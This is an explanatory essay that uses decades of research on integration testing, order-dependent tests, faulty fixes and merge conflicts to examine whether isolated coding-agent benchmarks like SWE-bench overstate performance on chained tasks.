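# Integration testing as a precedent for evaluating coding agents on chained tasks

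## Unit tests, integration tests and how coding agents are scored

Integration testing means running several parts of a program together to find faults in how they interact. Software engineers adopted it because parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. A similar worry now applies to coding agents, which are AI systems that change a software project's code on request. Most benchmarks give an agent one task at a time, each on a clean copy of the project, and count the tasks it completes. In ordinary use, agents often build on their own earlier changes, and some benchmarks from 2026 require them to do so.

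One question is what software engineers established about components that pass their tests alone but fail together. Another is whether a coding agent's high score on separate tasks likewise overstates how well it would do on a sequence of them. Answering the first does not settle the second, because a sequence of tasks differs in several ways from a set of components.

### Unit, integration and system tests

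A unit test checks one component, often a single function, on its own. The tester replaces the component's dependencies or holds them constant. The usual replacement is a stub, which behaves as the tester assumes the real dependency would. Stubs keep tests fast and make failures easy to locate, since only one real component is running.

In a hypothetical small banking program, one function saves a customer's balance to a database, and another reads the balance and prints it on the account page. The programmer who wrote the first function stored money in whole cents, a common way to avoid rounding errors, so $10.50 is saved as 1050. The programmer who wrote the second assumed the database holds dollars.

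The saving function stores amounts in cents, but the reading function expects dollars. Both pass their unit tests because each test replaces the database with a different stub. The saving test checks that $10.50 is recorded in its stub as 1050, while the reading test uses a stub that always returns 10.50 and checks that the page shows $10.50. When both functions use the real database, a customer with $10.50 sees a balance of $1,050.00.

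Each function does what its author intended. The mistake is in the second stub, which contains its author's assumption about the database. No test could expose that assumption because the stub replaced the only component whose behavior contradicted it.

An integration test runs several components together to check what passes between them. Here it would save $10.50 with the real saving function, read it back with the real reading function, and compare the two amounts. It would fail on the first run. A system test exercises the complete program as a user would, by logging in, making a deposit and looking at the account page. It would also catch the fault, but the tester would have more places to search for the cause.

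The number in the database is an example of shared state, which means anything one step writes and another reads, such as memory, a file, a database or a project's whole code repository. The two functions never call each other, so they can disagree only through shared state. A test that writes to a database also leaves data behind, so the next test's result may depend on which test ran first. Engineers deal with this by restoring the starting state, either by resetting the database before each test or by taking a snapshot and rolling back to it afterwards. Coding benchmarks do the same on a larger scale.

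### What a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read, edit and run the code in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as also controlling the text the model receives at each step. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model declares the task finished.

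The tools can be very simple. In the tests behind Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public table of scores, every model gets only a command line and must use standard commands to find the relevant files, edit them and produce a fix. Claude Opus 5 took just under ten minutes per task, at a cost of $1.29. Longer jobs need many rounds of the loop. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) recorded medians of 33 to 166 steps per run, depending on the model, and found little relation between the number of steps and the score.

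### The SWE-bench protocol

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that most current benchmarks for coding agents follow. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers host and discuss code. Users open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A developer who has written a solution submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it.

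Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's test files. Then they split each pull request in two. The changes to the test files became the tests for the task, and the remaining changes became the reference patch, the developers' own solution, which the benchmark treats as correct. (A patch is a file that lists lines to add and remove.)

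SWE-bench checked each task by running its tests before and after applying the reference patch. A fail-to-pass test fails before the patch and passes after it, so it covers the behaviour that the task adds. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and covers existing behaviour that must keep working. SWE-bench dropped tasks that would not install or run and tasks with no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Its reference patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, in a project of nearly 1,900 files.

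Scoring an agent on one task then goes as follows.

1. The harness checks out the base commit, the exact version of the repository on which the developers built their solution.
2. The agent receives that repository and the text of the issue. It does not receive the tests that will decide its score, which are therefore called hidden tests.
3. The agent edits the code until it declares the task done, and the harness saves the edits as a patch.
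4. The harness restores the base commit, installs the project, adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch.
5. The harness runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes.
6. The harness discards all the changes, and the next task begins from its own base commit.

Under the fifth step, a patch that resolves the issue but breaks one older feature scores zero, the same as no patch. Jimenez and colleagues labelled this outcome "Breaking Resolved" when they analysed failures. Evaluators following SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* score patches inside a Docker container, a sealed environment with its own installed software, so that results do not vary between computers.

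The models in the 2023 experiments received the issue and some files picked out by a search program, then wrote a patch without running anything, so they were not yet agents. The best of them, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The SWE-bench team then built SWE-agent, which it describes as the first agent for software engineering tasks, and which solved 12.47%.

Jimenez and colleagues run what they call "unit and system tests", and an agent's patch has to work with thousands of real files that other people wrote, so it would be wrong to call this unit testing of agents. An agent that stored cents where the rest of the program reads dollars could well fail, if a test covers the connection. However, the protocol isolates each task by starting it from a history that human developers wrote, so an agent never has to work with the consequences of its own previous patch.

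### Evaluation with and without the reset

A reference state is the repository with reference patches applied for all the earlier tasks. Isolated evaluation scores an agent on each task from a reference state, then resets the repository. Chained evaluation scores an agent on a sequence of tasks, each starting from the code the agent left after the previous one.

According to Jin and colleagues, every benchmark in the SWE-bench family uses the isolated form, including later versions with fresher or harder tasks. They built ChainSWE, a set of related bug fixes from real projects in chronological order, to run the same fixes in both forms. In ORACLE mode, the harness resets the container before each bug and applies the developers' patches for all the earlier bugs in the chain. In SEQ (sequential) mode, the harness commits the agent's own patch after each bug and keeps it for the next one. The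 agent restarts with an empty conversation each time, so only the code carries over. If a fix fails, the agent still moves on to the next bug, with the failed fix left in the repository.

The banking program shows how the two forms can differ. Suppose it stores balances in dollars, and a third function, which no test covers, reads the balance and prints it on a monthly statement. The first task is to switch storage to cents. The developers' patch updates the saving function and both functions that read the balance. The agent's patch updates the saving function and the account page, but not the statement function. All the hidden tests pass, so the agent gets full credit.

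The second task is to print a warning on the statement when a balance falls below $20. Under isolated evaluation, the agent starts from the developers' version, which converts cents correctly, so it passes by adding one comparison. Under chained evaluation, it starts from its own version, which shows 1050 cents as $1,050. The same comparison now gives no warning to a customer who has $10.50, so the agent fails unless it notices and fixes its earlier mistake. Isolated evaluation never tests this skill on the agent's own work.

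A reference state therefore replaces the agent's earlier work roughly as a stub replaces a database. It gives the next task what correct earlier work would have produced. Whether this substitution matters in practice depends on how often an agent's accepted patches differ from the developers' in ways that affect later tasks, which has to be measured.

### Single-task scores in late 2026

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies promote new models with coding benchmark scores and that other companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers reviewed them for fairness. Scores on it have almost no room left to rise. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6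 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark.

Those last few points probably don't all reflect skill. OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark in February, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. For instance, one set of tests imports a function by a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce reference patches or exact task details from memory for at least some tasks. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks in the whole benchmark, so it must pass most of the faulty ones, which is hard to do unless it saw the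 solutions in training.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. By July it had audited SWE-bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Newer benchmarks are less saturated. In Pigott, practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for large open-source projects. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 in SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. These scores are not directly comparable with the 97%, because Pigott gives partial credit and uses tasks selected for being difficult for current models. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. The tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench, but each is still evaluated in isolation,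 as a single request against one fixed version of a repository.

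## How parts that pass their tests fail together

The cents-and-dollars fault in the banking program got past two sets of tests that each looked complete to the programmer who wrote them. In the 1980s, researchers tried to define when a set of tests is complete enough to stop testing. They found that testing each part thoroughly is not enough to test the whole program thoroughly.

### Weyuker's axioms of test adequacy

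Nobody can try every possible input to a program, so a tester needs a rule for when to stop, which researchers call an adequacy criterion. Statement coverage, a common one, requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Branch coverage requires them to take every "if" both ways. Path coverage is much stricter, because the tests must follow every possible route from the start of the code to the end.

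In 1986, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed eight axioms that any reasonable criterion for test adequacy should satisfy. She extended the list to eleven in *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria* (1988). Most are common sense. For example, an empty set of tests is never adequate, and renaming a variable does not change whether the tests are adequate. Two of the less obvious axioms deal with how testing a whole program relates to testing its parts.

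Under the axiom of anticomposition, tests can be adequate for each of two components and still be inadequate for the two combined. This small program takes two numbers, a and b:

```
if a > 0:  x = 0
else:      x = 1

if b > 0:  y = 10 / x
else:      y = 0
```

The first half of the program sets x and the second half uses it. Suppose a tester runs the program twice, first with a = 1 and b = −1, then with a = −1 and b = 1. Each half has two routes through it, and the two runs cover both routes in each half, so the tests are adequate for each half by path coverage. But the combined program has four routes, and the tests cover only two. One of the untested routes, taken when a and b are both positive, sets x to 0 and then divides by it.

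Kaiser and Perry (1988) give the general form of this argument in *INFUSE Test Management*. If one component has p paths and the next has q, the two together can have up to p × q. Ten two-way choices in a row can produce 1,024 paths, but two well-chosen tests can take every branch. A tester relying on branch coverage would therefore get no warning of the division by zero, because the same two runs also cover every branch in the combined program.

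Kaiser and Perry worry more about components that call each other repeatedly than about components that run in a simple sequence, because repeated calls let each component change the conditions the other runs under in ways too complicated for a stub to imitate.

Antidecomposition runs in the other direction: tests can be adequate for a whole program and inadequate for a component inside it. Suppose a bank wants to charge 10% of any overdraft, and a programmer writes this function:

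```
def overdraft_fee(balance):
    if balance < 0:
        return balance * 0.10
    return 0
```

The third line has a sign error. For a balance of −$50, the function returns −$5, so the bank would pay the customer $5 instead of charging $5. The bank first uses the function in a savings program that refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance. Balances there can't fall below zero, so the faulty line never runs, even when the tests run every statement the savings program can reach. Such tests are adequate for the savings program but not for the function. The fault appears when the bank reuses the function in a program that allows overdrafts.

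Both axioms concern whether a set of tests is adequate, not whether the program is correct. Changing x = 0 to x = 2 in the first example makes the division safe, but the two runs still cover only two of the four routes. Adequate tests can also miss faults. Kaiser and Perry note that Weyuker's second paper demonstrates this weakness in the axioms, because some criteria satisfy all eleven but are plainly irrelevant to finding errors.

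The axioms are also only claims that such programs exist, so they don't show how often real components fail this way. Zweben and Gourlay (1989), in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, questioned whether the properties were fundamental enough to be called axioms, but the example of the two small programs above holds either way.

### Inherited code that nobody changed

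In a 1990 journal paper, Kaiser and Perry applied the axioms to object-oriented programming. A class bundles variables with the functions that work on them, called methods. A subclass inherits the variables and methods of an existing class, and can add new ones or replace some. Much of the appeal is reusing code that other people have already tested. Kaiser and Perry concluded that programmers must retest inherited methods in most of the contexts where they reuse them, though they had expected object-oriented programs to need less retesting after a change than conventional ones.

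In Kaiser and Perry's simplest example, a class has a variable v and a method J that sets v to 0. J passes its tests. Another programmer then creates a subclass with a new method K, which sets v to 1. J has not changed, but it now shares v with a method written under a different assumption about what v should hold. Kaiser and Perry imagine a class that manages windows on a screen, where J clears the screen and K puts a picture in the background. Calling K and then J would erase the picture. Tests of J in the original class cannot reveal this because that class has no K.

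A method can also change its behaviour when a programmer replaces something it calls. Suppose an inherited method redraws the display by calling a second method that draws each character. If a subclass replaces that second method with one that uses another kind of font, the redrawing method produces different results though its own code is unchanged. Kaiser and Perry would require new tests for the redrawing method.

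They allow one exception. The old tests still count if the subclass adds only variables and methods that do not interact with the inherited ones in either direction. New code therefore forces a retest only when it interacts with the old code, through a shared variable or a call.

The same technical report applies this idea in the design of INFUSE, a tool for managing changes to large programs. INFUSE first joins the modules that depend most heavily on each other, then joins the resulting groups. At each stage it replaces stubs with the real modules where they are available and selects the tests that used those stubs for rerunning. It can skip a test if the module it tests still relies on the same stubs as before and those stubs always return the same results. INFUSE also alerts programmers when several stubs stand in for one missing module, because the stubs may differ considerably, as the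 two in the banking example did.

### Victims, polluters and brittle tests

Tests can interfere with each other through shared state, as components do. Because each test clearly passes or fails, researchers can measure this interference by running the same tests in different orders. A test is order-dependent if its result changes with the order.

The example below has three tests for the banking program. They share one collection of accounts, which starts empty. The function `dollars` turns cents into a printed amount.

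```
accounts = {}

def test_deposit():
    accounts["Ann"] = 1050
    assert accounts["Ann"] == 1050

def test_new_bank_is_empty():
    assert len(accounts) == 0

def test_statement():
    assert dollars(accounts["Ann"]) == "$10.50"
```

The deposit test passes in any order, but it leaves Ann's account behind. The second test, which checks that a new bank has no accounts, passes alone but fails after the deposit test. *iFixFlakies* (Shi, Lam and colleagues, 2019) calls such a test a victim and the test that leaves the damaging state a polluter. The statement test fails alone, because Ann has no account yet, and passes after the deposit test. The paper calls this kind of test a brittle and the test it relies on a state-setter.

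Here the deposit test is both a polluter and a state-setter, because the record it leaves behind breaks one later test and lets another pass. Inherited state is therefore not harmful in itself, and a chain of coding tasks could in principle benefit from it too. If another test emptied the collection between the deposit test and the victim, the victim would pass. Shi and colleagues call such a test a cleaner.

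All of these were found in real projects. In Elastic-Job, a program for scheduling work, one test starts a job and never shuts it down, so a later test that assumes the job has shut down fails. Calling the shutdown function once between the two tests fixes the problem. In WildFly, a server for Java applications, a permissions test fails with a security error when it runs alone. It passes when it runs after another test that happens to look up a name, which triggers security setup that the permissions test needs.

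Shi and colleagues classified 110 order-dependent tests by running each one alone several times, and counted 100 victims and 10 brittles. These numbers do not show how common such tests are, because the tests came from a dataset of tests already known to give inconsistent results. The victims were also concentrated in a few places, with 71 of the 100 coming from two modules.

The causes were usually small. The search found 126 polluters, and all but three were single tests. For 48 of the victims, the project already contained a test that worked as a cleaner. Shi and colleagues built a tool that copies the useful lines from cleaners and state-setters into a repair, and about 70% of its repairs were a single statement.

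### How often tests depend on their order

Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, came closer to measuring a rate. Many testing methods reorder tests or run only some of them, which is safe only if the order does not matter. Of the 31 research papers on reordering tests that Zhang and colleagues found from 2000 to 2013, 27 assumed that tests were independent, and only one presented a method designed to cope with dependence. Several researchers had told Zhang and colleagues that dependence was not a significant concern in practice.

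They first looked for dependent tests that developers had already noticed. They searched five public bug trackers for phrases such as "test execution order" and read the first 450 matches. They found 96 dependent tests in 53 of these reports. At least 59 of the tests interfered through variables shared across the program, 10 through a database and 4 through files. The cause of the other 23 was unclear from the reports.

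In 94 of the 96 cases, the program was correct and a test failed only because of the order in which the tests ran. A single mistake caused 49 of these failures. The display library of Eclipse, a program for writing software, allows only one display object to be open at a time. A user ran tests that opened one without closing it, and the next 49 tests failed because each tried to open another. The developers investigated for more than a month before they realised that the library was working as designed.

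Zhang and colleagues then searched for dependent tests that nobody had reported. They took four Java programs with a total of 4,176 human-written tests and ran the tests in their usual order, in reverse, in random orders, one at a time and in pairs. They counted any test whose result changed as dependent. They found 29 (0.7%), with at least one in every program. Running each test alone exposed 23 of them, and the other six changed only when tests ran in a particular order. As in the iFixFlakies data, the dependent tests were unevenly distributed, with 18 of the 29 in one program that had only 75 tests.

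The true number could be higher, since nobody can try every order. One of the four programs has 3,875 tests, which form about 15 million ordered pairs, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that running all the pairs would take 58 days. Four of that program's dependent tests changed their result only when three tests ran in a certain sequence, so even running every pair would have missed them.

Starting each test in a fresh process prevents the interference, but in these four programs it made the tests take 10 to 138 times as long.

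The remaining two of the 96 reported tests are more serious, because they hid a real fault. Both belong to Apache CLI, a library that interprets command-line options. A variable in the library should hold "arg" from the start, but the code set that value only when a reset function ran. The two tests never called the function, so they failed when run alone. In the usual order they passed, because earlier tests had already called it. The fault was first reported in March 2004, and the developers fixed it in March 2007, once they understood that the test order had been masking it.

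The two Apache tests are brittles by Shi and colleagues' definitions. Running them together hid the fault and running them separately exposed it, the reverse of what happened in the banking program. Testing in sequence can therefore miss faults that isolated testing finds, even though it covers conditions that isolated testing cannot.

### The Mars Polar Lander

Leftover state hid a fault in the Apache case, but it probably caused the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. NASA launched the spacecraft on 3 January 1999 and lost contact with it on 3 December as it approached Mars, CBS News reported.

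NASA had already lost the lander's companion, the Mars Climate Orbiter, to a mistake very like the one with cents and dollars. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, supplied navigation data in English units although the specification called for metric ones, according to the congressional *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*.

The lander's case is less simple. Its touchdown sensors were meant to signal the flight software to stop the descent engines. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board to investigate the loss. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board sorted dozens of possible failures by plausibility. Its leading explanation follows.

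1. The lander unfolds its legs during the descent, at an altitude that Young put at about 4.8 kilometres, in remarks quoted by Spaceflight Now. The movement makes the touchdown sensors give a brief false signal.
2. The flight software stores the signal as a touchdown and never clears it.
3. At 40 metres above the ground, the software begins to use the touchdown data to control the engines. It reads the stored value and shuts them down at once.
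4. The lander falls the rest of the way and hits the surface at 22 metres per second, or about 50 miles per hour. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives this speed and the altitude of the shutdown.

The stored value is shared state. In the terms used for order-dependent tests, unfolding the legs was the polluter, the shutdown check was the victim, and a single instruction to clear the value before the software began to use it would have been the cleaner.

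The engineers knew that the sensors produced the false signal, and they had written a requirement that the software ignore it. According to Dr. Dobb's, however, the requirement did not describe the signal, and the software's designers did not account for it properly. What was known on the hardware side did not reach the software side in a usable form.

Testing missed the problem for two reasons. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) notes that no software, subsystem or system test plan required a check that the software could withstand brief false signals. Engineers ran a full test of the leg deployment before launch that might have revealed the flaw anyway, but they had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, as SpaceRef reported, so the test missed it. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the full test.

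The project did test the real parts together, but the result was falsely reassuring because the miswired sensors behaved like a stub that never produces a false touchdown. NASA concluded that engineers should rerun a test after correcting a defect in it or revising the hardware or software, unless they have a clear reason not to. More than ten years earlier, Kaiser and Perry had used the axioms to reach much the same rule for inherited code.

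Nobody can confirm that the lander was lost this way, because it sent no data during its descent. The investigators had to rely on designs, test records and ground experiments. In SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board described the evidence for a premature shutdown as "compelling" but listed six other plausible failures, including a surface too rough for the lander's design and a loss of control during the descent. Young's team called the shutdown the "most probable cause".

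The evidence that the flaw existed is stronger than the evidence that it destroyed the lander. SpaceRef reported that repeated ground tests after the loss confirmed the shutdown scenario. A lander that reached 40 metres with the false signal in memory would have shut down its engines, even if something else had already gone wrong.

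## What studies of human-written software found

Weyuker's axioms establish that well-tested parts can form a badly tested whole, and the Mars Polar Lander is probably one example. Since the 1970s, researchers have counted faults in real projects to find out how often this happens. They mostly studied faults between components at first, and later studied faults between changes, where a programmer's edit clashes with someone else's edit or with an earlier repair. A coding agent working through a sequence of tasks repeatedly changes the same program, so the studies of changes are the closer precedent.

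### Faults between components

The widely quoted figure that 39% of software errors are interface errors comes from Basili and Perricone's *Software Errors and Complexity* (1982). They studied a single program for planning satellite missions, with about 90,000 lines, mostly in Fortran. Its programmers filled in a form for each change they made. Basili and Perricone examined 231 of these forms, covering August 1977 to May 1980, from coding through maintenance. They counted 215 errors in 96 of the program's 370 modules (single routines).

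They sorted the errors into five classes. Interface errors involved "structures existing outside the module's local environment but which the module used". Their examples are an incorrect call to another routine and an incorrect declaration of a COMMON segment, a block of memory that several Fortran routines share. The definition therefore covers shared state and would include the cents-and-dollars fault in the banking program.

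Interface errors were the largest class, with 87 of 222 (39%), followed by errors in computation (19%), control flow (16%), data (14%) and initialisation (11%). There were 215 distinct errors, but the classes add up to 222 because some errors fitted more than one. Basili and Perricone warn that another analyst might have classified the errors differently.

They also found, to their surprise, that short modules had more errors for their length than long ones. Modules of up to 50 executable lines had 16.0 errors per thousand lines, compared with 6.4 for modules of more than 200 lines. They thought the most likely reason was that a short module has about as many interface errors as a long one, but in fewer lines. They also suggested that programmers may have taken more care over the long modules, or that the long modules still contained errors nobody had found.

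Perry and Evangelist reported a much higher share, 68%, for a large real-time system, which must respond within strict time limits. They used the same definition of an interface fault as Basili and Perricone. They published early results in 1985 and the completed analysis in 1987, in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*. As Perry and Stieg point out in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (1992), the 68% is a plain count, so it doesn't reflect how much trouble each fault caused.

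Perry and Stieg studied one release of an AT&T system with a million or more lines of C. After the release, they sent a questionnaire to the person responsible for each repair, and about two-thirds replied. Using the same definition, they classed 49% of the design and coding faults as interface faults. By their rough weighting, these faults took 56% of the repair effort.

The AT&T survey suits the question better than the satellite program does. AT&T logged faults only after developers had reviewed their code and run their unit tests, so these faults had already got past unit testing. Basili and Perricone's records of the satellite program begin with coding and don't show which errors a unit test had caught or could have caught.

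The 49% is a rough estimate, however. Perry and Stieg asked people to choose from 22 types of fault, then classified each whole type as either interface or non-interface. All mistakes in error handling and resource allocation counted as interface faults, although some may have involved only one component. People also answered from memory, one to nine months after the repair, and AT&T's management did not allow the researchers to check the answers.

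Design and coding faults made up only 28.8% of the problems that testers reported. The rest included duplicate reports, misunderstandings and faults in the test laboratory. Interface faults were therefore about 14% of all reported problems.

A 1991 study by Nakajo of two system products and two firmware products adds a little support. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's summary, *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022), two major patterns of error came from misunderstood hardware or software interfaces, and two other common sources were misconceptions about what a module or the whole system should do.

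### Why a share of faults is not a failure rate

The interface studies measure how many of the known faults lay between parts. They don't measure how often parts that pass alone fail together, which an engineer would need to know to say how misleading unit tests are.

Two programs can have the same share of faults at interfaces but very different proportions of faulty connections. For example, two programs might each have 2,000 connections between components and 40% of their faults at interfaces, but engineers find 10 faults in the first and 1,000 in the second. If each interface fault affects a different connection, 4 connections are faulty in the first program (0.2%) and 400 in the second (20%). Someone who assumed that well-tested parts would fit together would nearly always be right about the first program and often wrong about the second.

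Better unit testing can even raise the interface share. If the satellite programmers had written better unit tests and removed half of the errors that were not at interfaces, the interface share would have risen from 39% to 56% with the same number of interface errors. The gap between Basili and Perricone's 39% and Perry and Evangelist's 68% could have arisen this way, without any difference in how well the parts fitted together.

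Perry and Stieg's survey also shows that unit tests miss many faults inside single components. The other 51% of the design and coding faults were implementation faults, which had also got past unit testing. The largest single type, at 25%, was missing or inadequate functionality within a module or subsystem. If a program fails after passing all its unit tests, the tests may have been poor. Running the parts together can expose a fault that was already inside one component.

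### Repairs that introduce new faults

A programmer who repairs a fault can introduce another. In Basili and Perricone's study, programmers attributed 2% of errors to an earlier faulty repair. Basili and Perricone reviewed the programmers' error forms and raised the figure to 6%. They thought the programmers had often not known about the earlier repair, because it was several months old or someone else had made it. In Perry and Stieg's survey, respondents traced 7.3% of design and coding faults to an earlier incorrect fix. If they missed earlier repairs as Basili and Perricone's programmers did, this figure is probably too low.

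The share of repairs that go wrong is more useful than these shares of faults, because a programmer can apply it to the next repair. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, who estimated that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect. He wrote that the figure had exceeded 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% of the fixes were incorrect.

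Part of the difference between Jones's 7% and these figures may come from what each one counts. Jones counted only new defects, but a fix can also be incorrect because it leaves some of the old bug in place. The distinction matters to whoever works on the code next, because the bug left by an incomplete fix has already been reported, while nobody knows about a new defect yet. The operating systems were also a hard test because they were very large and their remaining bugs had survived everything the developers did before release.

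Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. They take this as a sign that the developers and reviewers didn't know the code well enough. Confirming this would also require knowing what share of the correct fixes came from developers new to the files, because if that share was also 27%, unfamiliarity wouldn't explain the errors.

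### Merges that only a test can fault

Programmers on a team usually work on separate copies of a project and later combine, or merge, their changes. Git, the most common tool for this, compares the edits line by line. If two people have changed the same lines in different ways, Git stops and someone has to decide what to keep. Git combines edits to different lines automatically, and the merge is clean as text.

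A clean merge can still produce a broken program. Suppose one programmer on the banking project switches the stored balance from dollars to cents and updates all the code that reads it, while a colleague adds a new page that reads the balance in dollars. Each version passes its own tests. The edits are in different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the new page shows balances a hundred times too large. Shen, Gulzar and colleagues call this a test conflict in *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects*, because the error appears only when the merged program runs. A build conflict appears earlier, when the merged code won't compile, for example because one programmer renamed a function while the other added a call to it under the old name.

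Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011), in *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, measured how often this happens. They repeated the merges that developers had made in nine open-source projects. Three of the projects, Git, the programming language Perl 5 and the storage system Voldemort, had substantial tests that the researchers could run, so they also built and tested each merged version of those. The counts below are derived from their results.

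| Project | Merges clean as text | Merges that then failed to build or failed tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,135 | 55 | 5% |
| Perl 5 | 171 | 58 | 34% |
| Voldemort | 122 | 20 | 16% |
| All three | 1,428 | 133 | 9% |

The overall 9% is close to Git's rate because most of the merges came from Git. A typical merge in Perl 5 was about seven times as likely to fail as one in Git. Projects differ in how their code fits together, how their developers divide the work and how much their tests cover, and three projects are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

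One sentence in the paper also gives a much higher failure rate, 33% of 399 clean merges. This is a slip, because 399 is the number of conflicts of every kind, including 266 textual conflicts that Git had already reported. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013), the longer version of the study, repeats the slip, but its introduction correctly states that a third of all conflicts were ones Git could not detect.

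Even the 9% could be too high or too low. Brun and colleagues counted a merge as a test conflict if the merged program failed its tests, and for simplicity they assumed that developers commit only code that passes. If one of the two versions was already failing, they could have counted a failure that the merge did not cause. They would also have missed any conflict in code that no test covers.

Kasi and Sarma found conflicts in 34% to 54% of merges in four popular GitHub projects, according to *BDCI* (2017). The comparable figure for Brun and colleagues' three projects is 24%, including textual conflicts. Nobody can overlook a textual conflict, so the relevant cases here are the clean merges that fail, where each programmer has good reason to think the work is finished.

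### How a merge queue works

Large companies have this problem every day, because thousands of engineers may be changing one repository. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes how Uber dealt with it. A main branch is "green" when it builds and passes all its tests, and "red" when it doesn't. In one week before Uber changed its system, the main branch of its iPhone code was green only 52% of the time. While the branch is red, engineers may get failures they did not cause, or build on code that someone will later remove.

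Before one release of Uber's app for riders, engineers added hundreds of changes within minutes. Each change had passed its tests individually, but together they made the app much slower. Engineers spent hours testing earlier versions to find the few changes responsible. New changes kept making the problem worse until Uber had to block them while it investigated.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also measured how often changes conflict, using nine months of data from Uber's iPhone and Android code. They looked at groups of changes that were waiting at the same time and touched the same parts of the program. They counted a real conflict when three conditions held:

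- all the changes except the last worked together
- the last change worked on its own
- the whole group failed.

This measurement, which the interface studies lack, shows how often changes that pass separately fail when combined. The failure rate was 5% with two such changes and 40% with 16.

The increase is no larger than small risks would produce by adding up. If each of 15 earlier changes had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with the sixteenth, the chance of at least one conflict would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, which is higher than Uber's figure. Larger groups gave a conflict more opportunities to occur, and these two numbers are not evidence that each additional change made the next conflict more likely.

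Delay also mattered. A change that was one to ten hours out of date when its author submitted it had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the main branch. The author had written and tested it against an older version of the program.

Uber's solution was a merge queue, which tests each change on the version of the code it will join rather than the version its author started from. The simplest queue takes one change at a time, adds it to a copy of the latest main branch, and accepts it only if all the tests pass. This is reliable but slow. With 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of testing for each, the last change in the queue would wait more than 20 days.

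Uber's system, SubmitQueue, saves time by testing several possible futures at once. Suppose Ann's change is first in the queue and Ben's is second.

1. The system tests the main branch with Ann's change added.
2. At the same time, it tests the main branch with both changes added. If it has machines to spare, it also tests the main branch with only Ben's change.
3. If Ann's change passes, it joins the main branch, and the test with both changes decides whether Ben's can follow.
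4. If Ann's change fails, the system rejects it, and the test with only Ben's change decides.

Ben's result is ready soon after Ann's, and either way it comes from a test of the program that Ben's change will join. But n waiting changes have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so three changes need up to seven tests and ten need up to 1,023. Only n of the results will be used, so SubmitQueue uses a statistical model trained on past changes to estimate which combinations it is likely to need.

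The estimate rests on a simple formula. Given that Ann's change has passed:

P(Ben's change passes on top of Ann's) = P(Ben's change passes alone) − P(the two conflict)

If Ben's change has a 95% chance of passing alone and a 5% chance of conflicting with Ann's, it has a 90% chance of passing on top of hers. An isolated test measures only the first of these probabilities. This calculation ignores the possibility that Ben's change fails alone but passes on top of Ann's because it needs something she added. Some tests depend on an earlier test in the same way, and running them in isolation would underestimate the chance of passing rather than overestimate it.

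SubmitQueue also skips combinations of independent changes. It treats two changes as independent if the parts of the program they affect, including parts that depend on the edited code, don't overlap. Kaiser and Perry allowed the same exception for inherited methods.

Checking for overlap is not quite enough, because a change can create a new dependency. Suppose Ann changes how the banking program stores balances, and Ben makes the monthly statement read the balance. The statement didn't use balances before, so Ann's change alone doesn't affect it, and Ben's change affects only the statement. The two changes have no affected part in common, but together they produce a statement that neither programmer has tested. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues handle this by comparing the dependencies before and after each change. In five months of iPhone code, only 7.9% of changes altered the dependencies.

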